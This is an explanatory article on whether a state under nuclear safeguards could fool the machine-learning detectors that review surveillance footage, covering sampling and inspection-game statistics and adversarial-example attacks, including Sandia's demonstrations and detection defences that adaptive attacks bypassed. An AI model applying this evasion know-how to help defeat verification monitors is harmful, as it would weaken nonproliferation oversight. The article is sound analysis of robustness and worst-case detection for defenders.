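# Could an inspected state fool the machine-learning tools used in nuclear safeguards?

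## How nuclear safeguards work and where learned models are used

Nuclear safeguards are the measures that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and regional bodies such as Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, use to verify that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. A plant that enriches uranium for reactor fuel can in principle enrich it further for a weapon, and a reactor that burns uranium makes plutonium, which can also be used in weapons. States that joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons without nuclear weapons have therefore agreed to report all their nuclear material and let inspectors check the reports. The inspectors look for diversion, which is the removal of declared material from peaceful use, and for material or activities that the state never declared.

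In the past few years, inspectors have begun using models trained on examples for the first review of some of their evidence. Much of that evidence comes from facilities run by the inspected state, meaning the government and the operators under its authority. A state that wanted to cheat would have a reason to study the models' errors and some influence over the data the models receive.

On 30 June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Of these, 144 had also accepted an additional protocol, which gives the IAEA more information and access to more places. The agency's totals for 2025 included nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, more than 24,000 seals checked and nearly 1,000 samples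 collected. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reported these figures from a video the agency showed at the symposium in November 2026.

### From a declaration to a conclusion

Verification starts from a state's declaration, which is its formal report of its nuclear material, facilities and activities. The declaration includes accounting reports on the material, answers to questionnaires about each facility's design and, for states with an additional protocol, a wider account of nuclear-related work. Most states now send these through a secure web portal, which 127 states had joined by mid-2025.

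Inspectors then test the accounts much as an auditor tests a company's stock. If a plant begins the year with 500 kilograms of some material, receives 200 and ships 180, its books should show 520 kilograms remaining. Suppose the operator measures everything in the plant and finds 519.2. The missing 0.8 kilograms is the material unaccounted for (MUF), the difference between the recorded and measured amounts. Some MUF is normal, because measurements are inexact and material clings to pipes, so the IAEA uses statistics to judge whether a given figure is larger than error would explain. The IAEA routinely evaluates the balance at every plant that handles material in bulk (such as powder, liquid or gas, which can't be counted as items) and that holds or processes more than one "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb.

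The agency can make its own measurements instead of relying on the operator's. Its inspectors visit to count and measure items and take samples. They send the samples to the IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria or to others in a network of 26 qualified laboratories. Some samples are of the nuclear material, and others come from the surroundings, where traces can point to undeclared processing.

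Inspectors cannot stay in a storage hall all year, so the agency uses seals and cameras. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it does not prevent them from doing so. Cameras run around the clock so that inspectors can verify, according to the IAEA, that nobody has had undeclared access to the material or misused the facility. Specialists call this continuity of knowledge. If an inspector measured a cask in March, and the seal and camera show no disturbance since, nobody needs to measure it again in September. Unattended radiation monitors serve a similar purpose, and many instruments now send their data to the agency's offices without an inspector having to visit.

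Analysts working away from the facilities buy commercial satellite images, including radar images, and gather trade data and open sources such as scientific papers. *The IAEA's Innovative Approach to Address the Challenges* (Schneeweiss, Stojadinovic and Baude, 2024) divides all the information the agency holds into what the state declares, what inspectors learn in the field, and all other relevant information.

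For each state, a group of IAEA staff compares the three sets. To plan its work, the group lists the "acquisition paths", the sequences of steps by which that state could obtain material for a weapon, and estimates whether each would take two years or less, two to five years, or longer. The IAEA checks short paths and sensitive materials most often and most intensively. It uses all this work to draw an annual conclusion about the state as a whole. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states, 137 of which had both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol. It concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities in 75 of those 137 states, but for 61 it could conclude this only about declared material.

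### What the inspected state supplies, hosts or operates

The state has a hand in nearly every kind of evidence, though not the same hand.

| Evidence | The state's part | The inspectors' part |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations and accounting records | Writes and submits them | Check them for consistency and against other evidence |
| Process data and operator measurements | Runs the plant and its instruments | Compare them with their own measurements |
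| Samples | Operates the places they come from | Take them and have them analysed |
| Seals | Hosts them | Attach and verify them |
| Cameras and unattended monitors | Hosts them, decides what happens around them and sometimes supplies the hardware | Review the data |
| Inspections | Receives the inspectors and arranges access | Choose what to examine |
| Satellite images | Controls what stands on the ground | Choose and buy them from commercial providers |
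| Open sources | Publishes some of them | Collect them and judge their relevance |

A state has the most direct control over its declarations, because it writes them. Its control over camera footage is less direct, but a reactor's operator decides which cask moves through the hall and when, and knows where the camera points. State and regional authorities also contribute equipment. The IAEA lists surveillance cameras for joint use and software for reviewing data collected in the field among the support it received from them in 2024–25.

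Authentication makes shared equipment workable by providing assurance that data come from the stated instrument and have not been altered since. But an authenticated camera image can still show a staged scene, so a state could deceive inspectors without altering the image.

The inspected state has the least control over satellite images, because it neither owns the satellites nor chooses the images. But it still decides what to build and what to leave in the open. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, a 2024 summary from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, lists manipulated satellite imagery among the risks of using AI on such sources.

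### How a learned detector sorts footage

Learned models have advanced further with camera footage than with the other kinds of evidence, because reviewing footage is tedious. *Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review*, an early account of the IAEA's work with two American laboratories, reports that reviewing one month of video takes several person-days for some facilities. Reviewers usually use motion detection, which flags changes in the picture but cannot distinguish a cask from a worker with a ladder.

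A learned detector is a model trained on examples to flag objects, events or patterns that an inspector should examine. In training, people label a set of images, for instance as "cask" or "no cask", and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model to bring its outputs closer to the labels, so nobody has to write rules describing what a cask looks like. The trained model then classifies new images, which means it assigns each one to a category, usually by computing a score between 0 and 1 and comparing it with a threshold that people have chosen.

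Suppose a camera over a fuel pond takes 10,000 pictures between two inspections, and 20 of them show a cask being moved. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags 118 pictures, so the inspector looks at those instead of all 10,000. Of those flagged, 18 show a cask and 100 do not. The 100 are false alarms, or false positives. The two cask pictures the detector did not flag are missed detections, or false negatives. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 might catch all 20 cask pictures but produce 1,500 false alarms. Raising it to 0.9 might cut the false alarms to ten but miss six cask pictures. These numbers are invented, but the trade-off is general. Sokolov (2021), in *Summary of the Working Group on AI for Safeguards Verification*, named accuracy and false alarms as the problems common to the agency's two main applications at the time, video review and the verification of spent fuel.

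A false alarm wastes about a minute of an inspector's time, while a missed detection could mean losing the one event the camera was there to record. An inspectorate therefore has good reason to set the threshold low and accept extra pictures, as long as the model still saves review time.

The miss rate of two in 20 is an average over casks that were moved routinely, in whatever light and at whatever angle they happened to have. It is a fair estimate of how often the detector will miss casks in next month's routine moves, but it doesn't predict how often the detector will miss casks whose handlers have planned to evade it.

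### Tools in service

The IAEA's own detector grew out of work on casks of spent fuel, which matter because spent fuel contains plutonium. In *Deep Learning Systems for Increased Safeguards Surveillance Review Productivity*, Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues (2021) trained a model to find and outline casks in surveillance pictures. It reached a mean average precision of 92.9% on 475 images. This measure reflects how many of the casks the model finds, how accurately it locates them and how many of its detections are real, so the figure does not mean that the model found 92.9% of the casks. A second model, which worked on short video clips, had some early success in recognising when a cask entered or left a pool.

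By 2024 the agency had built a system around such models. *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System* (Thomas, Pollack and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works at plants with CANDU reactors, a Canadian design, where casks carry spent fuel from the ponds to dry storage. Cameras send their pictures to dedicated servers, which run the models automatically. The results appear as flagged events in the Next Generation Surveillance Review software, which inspectors use to go through footage. The software can also fill in a draft list of activities for the inspector's report, but the inspector still analyses and interprets each event. In tests the detection accuracy was "far superior" to that of motion detection, though the paper's abstract gives no figure for the comparison.

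By the middle of 2025, the tool had moved beyond the laboratory, but only to a small part of a network of nearly 1,400 cameras. The IAEA had authorised it at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan.

The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), took a different approach to the same task. It built the Next Generation Model Trainer, which inspectors use to train their own detectors. Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance*, explain why a single detector would not work for all sites: no ready-made models exist for the relevant objects, the objects and activities vary greatly between facilities, and labelling takes a long time. The program therefore uses a separate model for each camera and each area of interest within its view.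 Each combines a large pretrained vision model, which turns images into compact numerical descriptions, with a small classifier, trained on the spot, which gives a yes or no for the task. To reduce labelling, the program uses active learning, in which it asks the inspector to label the images whose labels would improve the model most, and label propagation, which spreads a label from one image to others like it.

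Euratom's inspectors are now introducing the tool at installations across the European Union. In one example from the Joint Research Centre's *The JRC explains* (2026), it cut the number of events that needed focused manual review from 700 in a six-month period to 11. The centre says the tool still detects everything that matters and that each model is tested at length with inspectors before use. The IAEA, whose staff are among the co-authors of the 2026 paper, plans to add the trainer to its own review software.

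The 98% figure measures work saved, and the JRC does not publish a rate of missed detections alongside it. The figure does show how much now depends on the model's sorting, because 689 events that once got an inspector's focused attention no longer do. Nothing is lost if the model has sorted them correctly, but if someone has successfully made an event look unremarkable to the model, it is among those 689.

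The IAEA also uses machine learning to collect and process open-source items, which an analyst then validates, and document-processing software to read declarations that arrive on paper. It has introduced a chatbot that runs on an offline language model, mainly for administrative support. According to the Oak Ridge summary, the agency also applies AI to satellite images and scientific publications to check whether a state's declarations are complete. This use is more consequential because an error would affect the search for undeclared activities, for which inspectors have no list of items to count.

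### Tools on trial, and the limit the IAEA has drawn

FatCat, a prototype from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, lets a reviewer type a description and retrieve the footage that fits it. It uses multimodal models, which place pictures and text in a common numerical space. Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues (2026), in *FatCat*, tried the toolkit on images captured during a training exercise. The tool processed the images overnight, and the team showed the results to the participants on the last day. The participants liked the text search, which is evidence that it is useful to reviewers, but the exercise did not test how the tool would handle deception.

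Machine-learning analysis of spent-fuel measurements had also not reached independent use when Sokolov summarized the work in 2021. The models were trained on data from numerical simulations and were sometimes as accurate as traditional instruments.

"SGAi" is an initiative, not a single program. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) defines it as an effort to identify uses for AI in safeguards, deploy it and govern it through policies and procedures. The motives are a growing workload and a strained budget. The same document lists capabilities for which the agency still seeks outside help. These include better detection of changes and inconsistencies in large volumes of data, and the ability to evaluate how vulnerable unattended equipment is to threats from new technology, so the agency already recognizes the general risk. Much of the outside help comes through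 support programmes run by member states, most of which are themselves under some form of safeguards.

The clearest statement of what AI may decide is in the IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, the report of a January 2025 workshop that brought 30 outside experts to Vienna. According to the report, AI cannot replace analysts and inspectors "nor recommend safeguards conclusions", and people must validate its outputs. The report is not quite formal policy, because a disclaimer attributes its views to the participants. But the agency's Department of Safeguards edited it, and practice is consistent with it. The review software supports an inspector's decision, and Euratom's inspectors control the outcome of their reviews.

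This limit gives less protection than it may seem to. A detector that flags 11 events out of 700 doesn't produce a safeguards conclusion, but it determines which events an inspector will study closely. Inspectors can check a flag far more easily than they can confirm that an event was right to go unflagged. A model can therefore control most of what inspectors see, even if they draw the conclusions themselves.

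### The argument in four premises

The argument that an inspected state could fool these tools, and profit by it, needs four things to be true.

1. The detector has errors that someone can find on purpose.
2. The state can learn enough about the detector to find them.
3. The state can produce the inputs it needs through channels that it controls.
4. No other check would expose the deception.

The first premise requires that an opponent be able to find a detector's failures and reproduce them when needed. Occasional failures, which all detectors have, are not enough. In what researchers call evasion, the opponent exploits such a failure by giving a trained model an input chosen to make it err. A state might also try poisoning, which means influencing the training data so that the model learns the wrong thing. This is plausible where inspectors train a detector for each camera, because the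 state runs the hall where the training images are recorded.

To fool a model, a state would also need to know its weaknesses. The inspectorates do not give states their models, and a classifier made for one camera may have weaknesses that no other classifier shares. The state would then have to get the misleading input to the model. An altered image file would have to pass authentication, but a state could alter an object in a hall, supply a false reading from the operator's own instrument or submit a misleading document without breaking into the inspectorate's systems.

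The last premise matters most, because safeguards have never relied on cameras alone. If the detector misses the removal of a cask, an inspector counting the fuel in the pond may still find some missing, and perhaps a broken seal. Inspectors might also review a random sample of the footage that the model set aside. All the premises must hold for the same violation over the same period, and a state that can satisfy each of them somewhere may not be able to satisfy them all in any one place. The model should be compared with human reviewers, who also miss things when they work through 700 events in half a year's footage. The state gains from fooling the model only if its chance of being caught falls below what it was when people reviewed the footage.

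## How safeguards statistics allow for a state that plans its deception

For decades, safeguards specialists have calculated the detection probability, the chance that a verification measure reveals a given violation. They try to calculate it for a state that plans its violation with the inspectors' methods in mind, which makes it a more demanding figure than the test scores people usually quote for machine-learning detectors.

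The practice of allowing for planned deception is older than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Dresher (1962) pointed out that someone may lower the chance of detection by tampering with the items from which inspectors draw their sample. Ordinary quality control doesn't have this problem. When a manufacturer tests one light bulb in fifty, nobody is trying to keep the faulty bulbs out of the sample.

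### Inspection as a game

An inspection game is a mathematical model in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether another party obeys a rule. That party may want to break the rule and can choose how. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) traces the subject from test-ban studies in the 1960s to the period after 1968, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty turned attention to accounts of nuclear material. *Material Accountancy*, a chapter of *Compliance Quantified* (Avenhaus and Canty, 1996), describes those accounts as the fundamental technical basis of the IAEA's controls.

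The handbook chapter *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) extends an ordinary statistical test to a game. An ordinary test compares two hypotheses, such as "no material is missing" and "8 kilograms are missing". But a state could remove 8 kilograms all at once, a little each month, or from several places. Each plan produces different data, so the inspector needs a test that performs acceptably against the state's best plan.

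Suppose an inspector can make one visit in the next two months, and the state will know when the visit has happened. The state wants to break the rule once, and the inspector will catch it only by visiting in the same month. A successful violation is worth +1 to the state, being caught is worth −1, and obeying the rule is worth 0.

Tossing a coin to choose the month favours the state, which can wait to see whether the visit comes in the first month. Half the time it does, and the state can violate undetected in the second month. Otherwise, the state obeys. Waiting is therefore worth 1/2 to the state on average. If the inspector instead visits in the first month with probability 1/3, waiting is worth 1/3, and so is violating at once (a 2/3 chance of +1 and a 1/3 chance of −1). Any other probability would let the state average more than 1/3.

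*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) extends Dresher's game to a state that may violate several times, with a different reward each time. The inspector's best strategy does not depend on which violations the state intends or how much it values them, which inspectors seldom know. If the inspector can commit to this strategy, the state will comply for as long as inspections remain. The inspector can announce the odds of an inspection, provided that the result of the random draw stays secret.

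These ideas reached the IAEA early. Avenhaus helped to write the third volume of the agency's statistical manual, IAEA (1982), which includes game-theoretic results in its chapter on designing inspections. Avenhaus and Krieger acknowledge that some of the models treat idealised problems with no real application that they know of. But two parts of the statistics are in routine use, and both give a figure that allows for a state that plans its deception.

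### Random sampling

Take a store that holds N items, of which the state has falsified d, for instance by replacing them with dummies. Inspectors measure n items chosen at random. Any one falsified item has a chance of n/N of landing in the sample and 1 − n/N of staying out of it. If the items escaped independently of one another, the chance that all d escaped would be (1 − n/N)^d. Inspectors who want a detection probability of P need this to equal 1 − P, and solving for n gives:

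n ≈ N(1 − (1 − P)^(1/d))

The agency's safeguards glossary, IAEA (2022), gives this as the basic formula for sample sizes, with the result rounded up.

For 100 items, ten of them falsified, and a desired detection probability of 90%, the formula gives 20.6, so the inspectors measure 21. They could manage with 20, because the falsified items' chances of escaping the sample are not quite independent. With 20 items in the sample, the first falsified item has 80 chances in 100 of being outside it. If it is outside, the second has 79 in 99, and so on down to 71 in 91 for the tenth. Multiplying the ten fractions gives 0.095, so the detection probability is 90.5%. With 19 items it would be 89.1%, slightly below the target. In *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing*, Krieger and Burr found that for all cases relevant to safeguards, the exact calculation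 needs either the same number of samples as the formula or up to three fewer, so using the formula does not reduce the detection probability below the target.

Inspectors don't know d, so they calculate it from the amount of material that would matter. *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017), a training course from Los Alamos National Laboratory, uses the example of a power plant with 100 assemblies of low-enriched fuel, each containing 5.2 kilograms of uranium-235. The significant quantity for this material is 75 kilograms, so a state would have to replace at least 15 assemblies. The agency wants a 50% chance of detection in this case, which requires checking five randomly chosen assemblies. The inspectors also count all 100. For plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which a state could use more directly in a weapon, the course gives a target of 90%.

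Under this rule, the state's choice of which items to falsify doesn't affect its chance of being caught. In the 100-item store, it could falsify the ten oldest items or the ten hardest to reach, or study every inspection of the past twenty years before choosing. Any set of ten would have the same 9.5% chance of escaping detection, because the inspectors draw their sample at random after the state has chosen. They could publish the formula without weakening it, but they must be able to measure whichever items they draw. A state that falsified more than ten items would be easier to catch, as long as each falsification remained just as visible.

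That last condition matters because a state might take a little from many items instead of everything from a few. The glossary therefore distinguishes gross defects, where all or most of the declared material is gone, from partial defects and from bias defects, where only a small fraction is gone. Inspectors divide the sample among methods of different precision. In another of Geist's examples, a stratum (a group of similar items) has 200 items of 5 kilograms each, and the agency again wants a 50% chance of detecting the loss of 75 kilograms. It makes ten measurements: six for gross defects, three for partial defects and one, the most precise, for bias defects. One precise measurement is enough to detect an evenly spread loss, because the state would have to take 7.5% from every item, far more than the method's 1% uncertainty.

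Sanborn (1981), in *Some Sample-Size Considerations in Material Accountancy Verification*, considered it worthwhile for any method of calculating sample sizes to keep the detection probability dependent on the total amount falsified and not on how the state distributes it.

### What the sampling figure assumes

The formula gives the chance of selecting a falsified item, which equals the chance of detection only if measuring the item always reveals the falsification. The glossary calls these the selection probability and the identification probability, and warns that imperfect identification may leave the detection probability below the intended level. If inspectors sample 20 of the 100 items but measurement reveals a falsified item only half the time, their chance of catching the state drops from 90.5% to about 66%. If the state has a dummy that always passes the measurement, the chance is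 zero, even if the inspectors measure all 100 items.

A learned model that interpreted the measurements would enter the calculation at this point. Drawing items at random would still protect inspectors against a state that chose carefully which items to replace, but not against one that chose dummies to fool the model.

The inspectors also need a correct list of items to sample from. A modern counterpart to the tampering Dresher worried about is "borrowing", the glossary's term for two facilities taking turns to show inspectors the same material. The IAEA can respond by inspecting both facilities at once or within a short period, or by arriving at random times and at short notice.

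A less obvious assumption is that all items in a stratum contain the same amount of material. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines what happens when the amounts vary and the operator takes the material it needs from as few items as possible. A variation on Geist's power plant shows the effect. Five randomly chosen items give about a 56% chance of catching a state that must falsify 15 of 100. If ten of the items held 7.5 kilograms each, the state could obtain its 75 kilograms from those ten, and the same sample would catch it only 42% of the time. Inspectors can find this loss in advance by looking at how much the declared masses vary.

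### Material unaccounted for

Sampling catches a state that has falsified its records. A state could also remove material and adjust its accounting records to show the reduced amounts. Measurements of individual items would then match the records, but the loss would appear in the material balance, where the state would hope inspectors mistook it for measurement error. To detect such a loss, inspectors test the material unaccounted for (MUF), which for a given period is the opening inventory, plus what came in, minus what went out, minus the closing inventory.

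Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, set out the standard test. If nothing is missing, MUF varies around zero because of measurement error. Its spread is the standard deviation σ, which combines the uncertainties of all the measurements in the balance. If the state has removed an amount M, MUF has the same spread but varies around M. The inspectors raise an alarm when MUF exceeds a threshold of zσ, where the false-alarm rate they are willing to accept determines z. For a rate of 5%, z is 1.645. The chance of an alarm when M is missing is then:

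detection probability = Φ(M/σ − z)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a bell curve below a given value. If the loss is 3.3 times the measurement uncertainty, the result is Φ(3.3 − 1.645), or about 95%.

At the IAEA, a false alarm means investigating a country over material that was never missing. The glossary gives 1% as a typical false-alarm rate, which raises z to 2.33 and lowers the chance of detecting the same loss to about 83%.

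The size of the plant matters even more. The significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kilograms, so a ratio of 3.3 requires an uncertainty (σ) of about 2.4 kilograms. If a plant handles 800 kilograms a year with an overall uncertainty of 1%, σ is 8 kilograms and the ratio is 1. The detection probability is then only 26%, even with a 5% false-alarm rate. The agency can use these statistics to estimate how likely inspectors are to miss a planned diversion, and so where it also needs seals, cameras and other measures.

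### Losses spread over several periods

A state might take a little nuclear material in each accounting period so that no single balance looked alarming. Avenhaus and Zamir treat this as a game in which the state chooses how to divide a fixed total loss among the periods, and the inspectors choose any test that keeps to an agreed false-alarm rate for the whole sequence.

When the measurement errors follow a normal distribution, the best test adds up the MUF figures and ignores how they vary from period to period. Its detection probability is again Φ(M/σ − z), where M is now the total loss and σ is the uncertainty of the sum. This probability is the same however the state divides the loss, so the inspectors can guarantee it. The proof also shows that for at least one way of dividing the loss, no other test with the same false-alarm rate does better, so this is the highest detection probability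 they can guarantee.

This is partly because each period's closing inventory is the next period's opening inventory. When the inspectors add the balances together, the intermediate inventories cancel, leaving a single balance for the whole span.

The chance of catching a state can depend heavily on the choice of test. Suppose a state takes 8 kilograms in twelve equal monthly portions, and the errors of the monthly balances are independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.7 kilograms. (In practice, neighbouring balances share an inventory, so their errors are related.) With a 5% chance of any false alarm over the year, testing each month separately catches the state about 44% of the time, while testing the yearly total catches it about 95% of the time.

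The drawback is that the inspectors have to wait until the end of the year. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion before the state could turn the material into a weapon component. According to Avenhaus and Krieger, the agency estimates that this would take seven days for metallic plutonium and up to one year for low-enriched uranium. The theorem assumes that early detection has no special value and that the state fixes its plan at the start. Avenhaus and Zamir also study a two-period game in which early detection matters and the state can abandon its plan after an unfavourable first balance. In that game the inspectors do use their option to raise an alarm early, but the equations are so complex that they can only be solved numerically, and the simple formula no longer applies.

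The value of σ is itself an estimate, but according to the glossary, evaluators have traditionally treated it as the true value. *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards calculations* (2016), by IAEA researchers, examines how much the number of measurements behind such estimates affects the results. A moderate error in σ is tolerable. If the true σ is 25% larger than the inspectors believe, the detection probability falls from 95% to about 91%, and the false alarm rate rises from 5% to about 9%.

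A state could also gain from measuring its material badly, since a large σ makes a loss harder to detect. The IAEA partly guards against this by comparing each plant's σ with international standards for accountancy measurements, so persistently poor measurement would attract attention.

### Why a detector's test score is a different kind of figure

A learned detector is usually scored by its average performance over a set of test examples. Suppose the test set shows a cask leaving a hall in ten equally common scenarios, which differ in lighting, angle and what else is in the picture. The detector catches 99% of casks in nine of these scenarios and 20% in the tenth. Its average is 91%, slightly better than the 90.5% from sampling 20 items out of 100. But if a state knows about the tenth scenario and can arrange it, the detector has only a 20% chance of catching the cask.

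The randomness in the sampling figure comes from the inspectors' draw, which the state can't influence. In the detector's score, it comes from how often each scenario occurs, and the operator of the hall has considerable control over that.

Repeated movements may help inspectors less than they would expect, because a trained classifier normally produces the same output for the same picture. If a diversion took ten cask movements and each had an independent 20% chance of being flagged, the classifier would flag at least one 89% of the time. But the 20% may mean that it always flags one in five variants of the tenth scenario and never flags the rest. A state that could reproduce an unflagged variant closely enough might repeat it ten times with little added risk.

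### What a worst-case figure would require

To calculate a worst-case figure for a learned detector, someone would first have to specify what the state can do: which objects it can move, how it can cover or light them, and what it can place in front of the camera. The figure would be the lowest detection probability anywhere in that range, at a false-alarm rate inspectors could accept. Testing more examples won't establish it unless the tests cover the whole range or a proof covers the gaps between them. Adversarial training, which trains a model on the most damaging inputs an attack can find, is meant to improve worst-case performance but doesn't by itself guarantee a minimum detection probability.

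Such a calculation is feasible for a simple enough instrument. *Cerium ruthenium low-energy antineutrino measurements for safeguarding military naval reactors* (2021) considers how inspectors could monitor a submarine's reactor from outside by counting antineutrinos, particles that a working reactor gives off. To protect military information about the reactor's power, the scheme lets the host country vary the distance between reactor and detector within an agreed range. Because the inspectors must keep false alarms below 5%, the host could choose an arrangement that forces them to set a high alarm threshold. The study therefore calculates the probability of detection under the arrangement least favourable to the inspectors, which gives them a minimum they can rely on whatever the host chooses.

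The calculation is manageable because the host can vary only a few quantities, and the detection probability and false-alarm rate each move in one direction as the distance limits change, so the worst case must lie at an end of the range. A camera picture has millions of pixel values, and nothing guarantees that a detector's score will move in one direction as the scene changes. The worst case could therefore be any of the pictures a state could produce, and it is hard even to specify which pictures those are.

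The older figures also depend on assumptions, as the dummy that always passes shows, but inspectors can examine most of these assumptions one at a time. They can measure reference standards to estimate an instrument's error, compare the masses of items, and count what is in the store. The corresponding assumption for a detector is that it has no exploitable weakness in any scene the state could create, and no comparably simple check would confirm that.

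Inspectors could, however, apply the sampling rule to the events the detector doesn't flag. In the Joint Research Centre's example, 689 of 700 events no longer received focused review. If a diversion would appear in at least ten of those 689, a person reviewing 142 at random would have a 90% chance of seeing at least one of the ten, however the state had fooled the model. Adding the 11 flagged events would bring the total to 153 reviews instead of 700. If the diversion would appear in only one event, the same chance of seeing it would require 621 random reviews, eliminating nearly all the reduction in reviews. Both figures assume that the reviewer would recognise the event on seeing it.

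## Whether a learned detector has errors that can be found on purpose

The hall with one weak scenario in ten was invented, but researchers have been deliberately finding real weaknesses in image models for more than a decade. They take a picture the model classifies correctly and calculate a change that makes it fail. In AI 100-2, its taxonomy of such attacks, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces the idea to studies of spam filters in 2004 and earlier, and dates the first effective method for neural networks to 2013.

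### What an adversarial example is

To a computer, a picture is a long list of brightness values. Call the list x and the model's answer f(x), for instance "cask". An adversarial example is a slightly different list, x + δ, that satisfies two conditions:

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The change δ alters the answer, and its size is at most ε. Researchers usually measure the size in one of two ways. The first is the largest change to any single value. Brightness usually runs from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets every value in the picture move by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range. The second is the straight-line distance between the two lists, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

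The limit is meant to keep the correct answer the same. Without it, an attacker could replace the picture of a cask with one of an empty floor, and a different answer from the model would not be an error.

NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the model, and black-box if the attacker has little or none. Researchers mostly study white-box attacks to learn how a model performs against the worst possible opponent, though they don't expect every opponent to know that much.

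### Why gradients reveal these changes

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, or weights, to reduce its loss, which measures how wrong its answers are. For each weight, the training algorithm calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and by how much. Together, these values form the gradient.

Anyone who has the model can do the same calculation with the weights fixed and the picture free to vary. The gradient shows which way to change each brightness value to make the answer worse. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (Short, La Pay and Gandhi, 2019), from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear-security laboratory, illustrates this with a picture of a horse. The network classified the original picture as a horse with 86.66% confidence. After one small step along the gradient, the picture looked almost the same to the human eye, but the network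 classified it as a bird with 100% confidence.

Such small changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. Suppose a model multiplies each of a million brightness values by a weight of 0.001 or −0.001 and adds up the results to get a score. Randomly raising or lowering each value by 0.01 typically shifts the score by about 0.01, because most of the changes cancel. Raising the values with positive weights by 0.01 and lowering the others by 0.01 shifts the score by 10, a thousand times as much. Real networks are more complicated, but many of them respond to small changes in roughly this way.

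The same arithmetic explains how a model can do very well on ordinary tests and still have these errors. Dust, flicker and camera noise, like the random changes, almost never line up with the weights, so a test on many thousands of routine pictures may not include one that reveals the problem. Short and colleagues trained a network to 91.91% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. The strongest attack they tried cut its accuracy to 10.60%, about the same as guessing.

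They also found that a one-step attack reduced the accuracy to 14.98%, while a version that took repeated steps, normally a stronger method, reduced it only to 46.80%. This was probably because of the settings. Someone who had run only the repeated-step version would have thought the network far more robust than it was.

### Sandia's attacks on safeguards images

Other researchers at Sandia have tried the method on pictures relevant to safeguards. In *Deep Deception*, Farley, Gastelum and Shead (2022) presented a model that recognises hyperboloid cooling towers, the wide, curved towers found at many power stations. When they changed a picture of a tower almost imperceptibly, the model classified it as not a tower. They could also make the model detect a tower in a picture that had none. They changed only the pictures, not the model.

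A missed detection would help a state hide a site. A state could also use false alarms to waste analysts' time or make them lose confidence in the tool.

A 2023 report by Farley and Katinas, also called *Deep Deception*, used pictures of cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process. These cylinders carry uranium into and out of the plants, so inspectors have to keep track of them. The pictures came from a collection named Limbo. *Data Validation Experiments with a Computer-Generated Imagery Dataset for International Nuclear Safeguards*, by Gastelum, Shead and Marshall, describes it as a mixture of real and computer-generated images, which they created partly because openly available pictures of such objects are rare.

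Farley and Katinas trained a highly accurate model to recognise the cylinders, which appear at various angles and among distracting objects. They then altered a subset of the images in ways people could not see, and the model misclassified every one. The attack also worked on images containing more than one target object. This is relevant to the IAEA because its first cask model had to find and outline casks within a larger scene.

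The result depends on the researchers having edited the image files and having had access to the model. An inspected state would have to edit the files without failing authentication, or produce the same effect in front of the camera. The researchers needed the model because they used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses the model's gradients to search for the smallest change that produces an error.

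The third condition is that they attacked only a subset. The true success rate can be lower than a perfect score on a small sample suggests. If the subset had been 20 images chosen at random, 20 successes would be consistent with a true success rate as low as 86%. This condition matters less than the other two, because an 86% success rate would serve a state nearly as well as 100%.

Neither demonstration attacked a detector that the IAEA or Euratom uses. There is still little reason to expect those detectors to be exempt, since NIST describes adversarial examples as widespread across model designs and applications. Only testing a particular detector could establish how vulnerable it is.

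### Checking for altered pictures

Farley and Katinas also demonstrated a countermeasure based on the fast Fourier transform, which rewrites a picture as a sum of wave patterns. These range from broad areas of light and dark to single-pixel detail. Most of the strength in an ordinary photograph is in the broad patterns. An attack that slightly changes thousands of pixels separately tends to strengthen the fine patterns, so a program may be able to detect an alteration that people can't see.

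An attacker who knew about this check could look for a change that both fooled the classifier and left the wave patterns looking normal. Researchers call an attack adaptive if it is designed with knowledge of the defence. Farley and Katinas mention no adaptive test in their summary, so the demonstration supports only the claim that the check can catch alterations by someone who wasn't trying to avoid it.

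Similar checks have a poor record. NIST reports that Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and that another team later defeated 13 published defences by designing an attack for each. Many defences had been tested only against existing attacks.

There is also a theoretical reason for doubt. NIST cites a result by the computer scientist Florian Tramèr that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly. Suppose a checker never rejects an unaltered picture, and that for every picture altered by up to ε, either the checker rejects it or the model classifies it correctly. If someone alters a picture by up to ε/2, we can search everything within ε/2 of the altered picture for a version that the checker accepts. The search must succeed because the original is within that range and the checker accepts it. Any version the search finds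 is within ε of the original, so the model must classify it correctly.

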